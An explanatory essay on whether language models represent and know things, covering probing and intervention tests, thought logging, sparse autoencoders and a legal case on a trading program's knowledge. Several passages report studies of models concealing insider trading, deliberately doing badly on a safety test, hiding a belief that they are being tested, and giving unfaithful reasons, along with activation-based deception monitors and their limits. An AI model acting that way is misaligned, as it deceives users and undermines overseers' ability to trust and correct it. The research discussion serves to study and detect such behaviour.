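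The 2020 paper concludes that researchers should use the best probe they can find, because Shannon's theory doesn't distinguish a probe that finds grammar in the activations from one that learns to do the grammar itself. That is true of mutual information, but it seems a good reason to measure something else if we want to learn about the model. A probe that does all the grammar itself is like the chess program that consults Aaronson's waterfall, where the program works out the moves and the waterfall contributes nothing.

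Even a very simple probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Suppose a tiny network chooses between "wave" and "waves". It contains two numbers, *a* and *b*, which are both 1 when the subject is singular and 0 when it is plural, but its last step uses only *b*. A probe can read the answer perfectly from either number, so it can't show that *a* has no effect on the choice. We can find that out by replacing each number in turn with the result of a coin toss. The network still always chooses the right verb when we replace *a*, but it is right only half the time when we replace *b*.

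### Testing whether the model uses it

Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property of the model's input if it meets three criteria:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

She takes these from existing philosophical accounts and treats them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as strictly necessary and sufficient conditions. Her main interest is in how to test them. A probe tests for information. To test for use, we have to interfere with the model:

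1. Train several probes that succeed at reading the property and are no more complicated than the later layers of the model. They stand in for whatever those layers do with the information, which we don't know.
2. Alter the activations so that every one of these probes becomes less certain about the property. For example, a probe that was 99 per cent sure that the subject was singular had only 0.08 bits of uncertainty. If it is now 50 per cent sure, it has 1 bit.
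3. Check that probes for other properties give nearly the same answers as before.
4. See whether the model does its task worse.

Harding illustrates the need for the third step with the sentence "The man with the children [MASK] at us", where BERT correctly rates "waves" as more likely than "wave". If we remove the information that "man" is singular and BERT then rates the two verbs as equally likely, it seems to have been using that information. But it might instead have failed because we accidentally scrambled its record of which noun goes with the verb.

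In practice nobody can check every other property, and Harding expects researchers to relax this requirement. The test can also miss information that the model does use. If our tiny network switched to *a* whenever *b* was unreadable, we could erase *b* and see no change, even though the network had been using *b* until then.

Harding's test for misrepresentation works in the opposite direction. Suppose BERT wrongly marks "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and we suspect it represented "waltzes" as a verb. We shift the activations towards "noun" and change nothing else. If BERT now marks the sentence as grammatical, it had probably misrepresented the word.

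The best-known test of this kind used the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the moves of Othello games, and found that they could use probes to read from its activations which squares held black and white pieces. As Chalmers recounts, they then altered the activations so that a black piece on one square would read as white. The network's next moves suited the altered board rather than the real one. This is much the same evidence as the ants on stilts provided, since in both cases experimenters falsified an internal record and the system acted as if it were true.

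*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts much of Harding's approach but drops the third criterion, misrepresentation, which is supposed to explain a model's failures. The paper argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own, so we don't need to look for misrepresentation to find out whether a state represents something. Chalmers also doubts that the criterion helps to determine what a state represents, and sees it more as a condition that any good theory has to meet. They may be right about representation, but we still need the criterion for knowledge, because a model that knows that a square is black has to differ from one that merely treats it as black.

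### Reading beliefs from the inside

Chalmers argues that we need to know more than which concepts are active in a model. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". We also need to know the model's attitude to the whole statement, because a model that believes there has been an earthquake is very different from one that has an earthquake as a goal.

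Chalmers therefore proposes a project called thought logging. A second system would examine a model's internal states and keep a list of its beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. While the model was playing chess, for example, the log might record that its goal was to win, that it gave a certain move an 80 per cent chance of winning, and that it then adopted the goal of making that move. The log couldn't include every attitude, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, or the most important ones.

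The project descends from a problem that David Lewis posed in 1974. Given all the physical facts about a man called Karl, how could we work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean? Flint's sealed container poses a similar problem, except that we don't know in advance whether it contains anything that has beliefs and wants. Lewis's problem is more practical for AI than for people, because we can have nearly all the relevant facts about a program, whereas nobody has all the physical facts about a person.

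Existing methods are a long way from solving it. In one experiment that Chalmers describes, Kevin Meng and colleagues found the layers of a language model that mattered most for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They altered one of these layers so that the model completed the sentence with "Rome" instead, and it then also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. The result resembled a change of belief, but the altered model did not answer "the Eiffel Tower" when given "Rome has a tower called", which someone who believed the tower was in Rome could do. Such edits also seem to depend on particular words, with "cheese" and "fromage" handled separately.

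Another method, the sparse autoencoder, sorts activations into a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic used one with 34 million features on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model talked about the bridge constantly. Just under half of the features seemed interpretable, though Claude itself did the interpreting. Unlike a probe, this method can find things that nobody thought to look for. But it mostly finds concepts, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to use it to find goals or probabilities.

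### How far to trust the readings

People disagree about how many of a network's parts have a clear meaning. Astral Codex Ten describes how a feature that researchers had labelled "God" could turn out to respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no apparent connection to religion. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire is more optimistic. After preliminary checks of the model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that around 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main function. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, collects reactions ranging from talk of a historic breakthrough to interpretability researchers calling the work fine.

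*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) comes closer to what Flint wanted. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained simple probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One training set came from telling the model to be honest or deceptive, and another from short role-plays. They then tried the probes in more realistic situations, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. Given one deceptive and one honest response, a probe rated the deceptive one higher for deception 96 to 99.9 per cent of the time, depending on the situation. With the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, it caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses.

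These numbers are impressive, but the probe would be less useful if deception were rare. Suppose a model deceives people in one answer in 1,000. In 100,000 answers, the probe would catch about 95 of the 100 deceptions but also flag 999 honest answers, so only about 9 per cent of the answers it flagged would be deceptive. The study also measured whether the model contained the information, not whether it used it, so a probe could in principle be responding to the topic of deception rather than an intention to deceive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the probes promising but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

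A newer method, introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), does not require researchers to choose what to look for. They train one copy of the model being studied to describe an activation in words, and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. The descriptions produced for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested and didn't say so. On a benchmark in which AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than those using the baseline methods.

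This is the kind of unreported belief that worried Flint. But the training rewards only reconstruction. It doesn't directly reward readable or true descriptions, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. A good reconstruction also shows only that the description captures information in the activation, not that the model uses that information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods.

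*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim at a full understanding of how models work, and now concentrates on research that should help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that it is becoming harder to tell what models are thinking from what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already bases some monitors of its deployed models on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

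### Does a language model know anything?

The case that language models know some facts is fairly strong. The Othello network has an accurate record of the board and uses it to choose moves, though the record can be wrong. Chalmers makes a similar point about language models' answers. If a model gives the same answer however we word the question, that suggests it has a belief, which is true or false depending on whether the answer is right. If its answer changes with the wording, it may have no settled belief. By this standard, a model could know that Paris is the capital of France but have no belief about the date of some obscure battle, even if it happens to give the right one.

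The Othello network was trained only on lists of moves but still kept track of the board, which counts against the objection that a language model only knows about words. Chalmers thinks that language models can represent at least the structure of the world beyond language, though he finds the question tricky. If Strawson is right that only beings with experiences can believe anything, a language model must also have experiences to have beliefs, and no probe can currently show whether it does.

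Responsibility is the hardest entry in the table to fill in. Unlike Brandom's parrot, a language model can say what follows from a claim, defend it, and withdraw it when someone points out a mistake. But the reasons it gives may not be the ones that led to its answer. In a 2023 study that Chalmers cites, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct option was always A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, and defended their answers with reasoning that didn't mention the pattern. So we can't treat a model's ability to produce reasons as evidence that it was guided by them. This doesn't show that models can't be responsible for their beliefs, since people also invent respectable reasons for what they already think.

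### The robot vacuum and the court

Suppose we suspect that Flint's robot vacuum has learned to recognise when its owner is annoyed. We could test this without asking it anything. Detecting annoyance in its stored videos with a powerful probe would tell us little, because the probe could do the same with videos from any camera. It would be better evidence if a very simple probe could read annoyance from a few of the vacuum's internal numbers, whichever person or room its camera was recording. We could then change those numbers to "calm" while the owner was shouting. If the vacuum stopped keeping its distance and drove into the owner's feet, we would have good evidence that it understood something about annoyance and was using that understanding.

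If nothing changed, we couldn't conclude that the vacuum was ignorant. Harding's criterion of use is relative to a task, and the vacuum might have a theory of human psychology that it doesn't need for cleaning floors. Flint explicitly wanted to count knowledge that a system never acts on, like the map on the sinking ship. So an owner might reasonably worry as soon as the information is in a form that the vacuum's own processor could easily use. This will produce some false alarms, but an owner who switches off a harmless vacuum only has to sweep the floor by hand.

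In April 2017 a fault cut off Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange from outside market prices. Few orders were left on the exchange, and a trading program belonging to another company, B2C2, used a fallback price that its programmer had set for such situations. It sold about 309 ether at 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the going rate, to customers whose positions the exchange was closing automatically. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

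Quoine argued that the contracts were void because of a mistake. This depended partly on whether B2C2 knew that the buyers were mistaken about the price, but no human at B2C2 was aware of the trades when they happened. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from the time he wrote the program until the contracts were made. He had not known of any such mistake, so B2C2 won. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and any such trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

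The court could look to the programmer because the program did only what he had told it. The trial judge had left open what to say about an artificial intelligence that might have a mind of its own. In July 2025 the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, took up the problem in a discussion paper on AI. Some kinds of liability require that a person knew or intended something. An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't be liable, and the people behind it may not have known what it would do. The Commission warned that sometimes nobody would be liable for the harm. It discussed giving some AI systems legal personality as one radical answer, but did not recommend reform.

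Examining the internal states of B2C2's program could have shown that it had registered the shortage of orders, but this would not have helped the judges much. They had to decide who should bear a loss, and knowledge mattered because it is unfair to take advantage of a mistake that one knows about. A program can't behave unfairly unless it can answer for what it does, and this one also had no money to compensate anyone. So the court reasonably looked for a person who could be responsible, even though the program had more information about the market that day than its programmer did.

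When a program learns, its programmer's knowledge will often be of little use to a court, and judges may want evidence of what the program itself had learned. They would still need to decide which person or company should be held responsible for it. The rule in *Quoine* doesn't help the robot vacuum's owner, because the danger is that the vacuum has learned something its programmer doesn't know.
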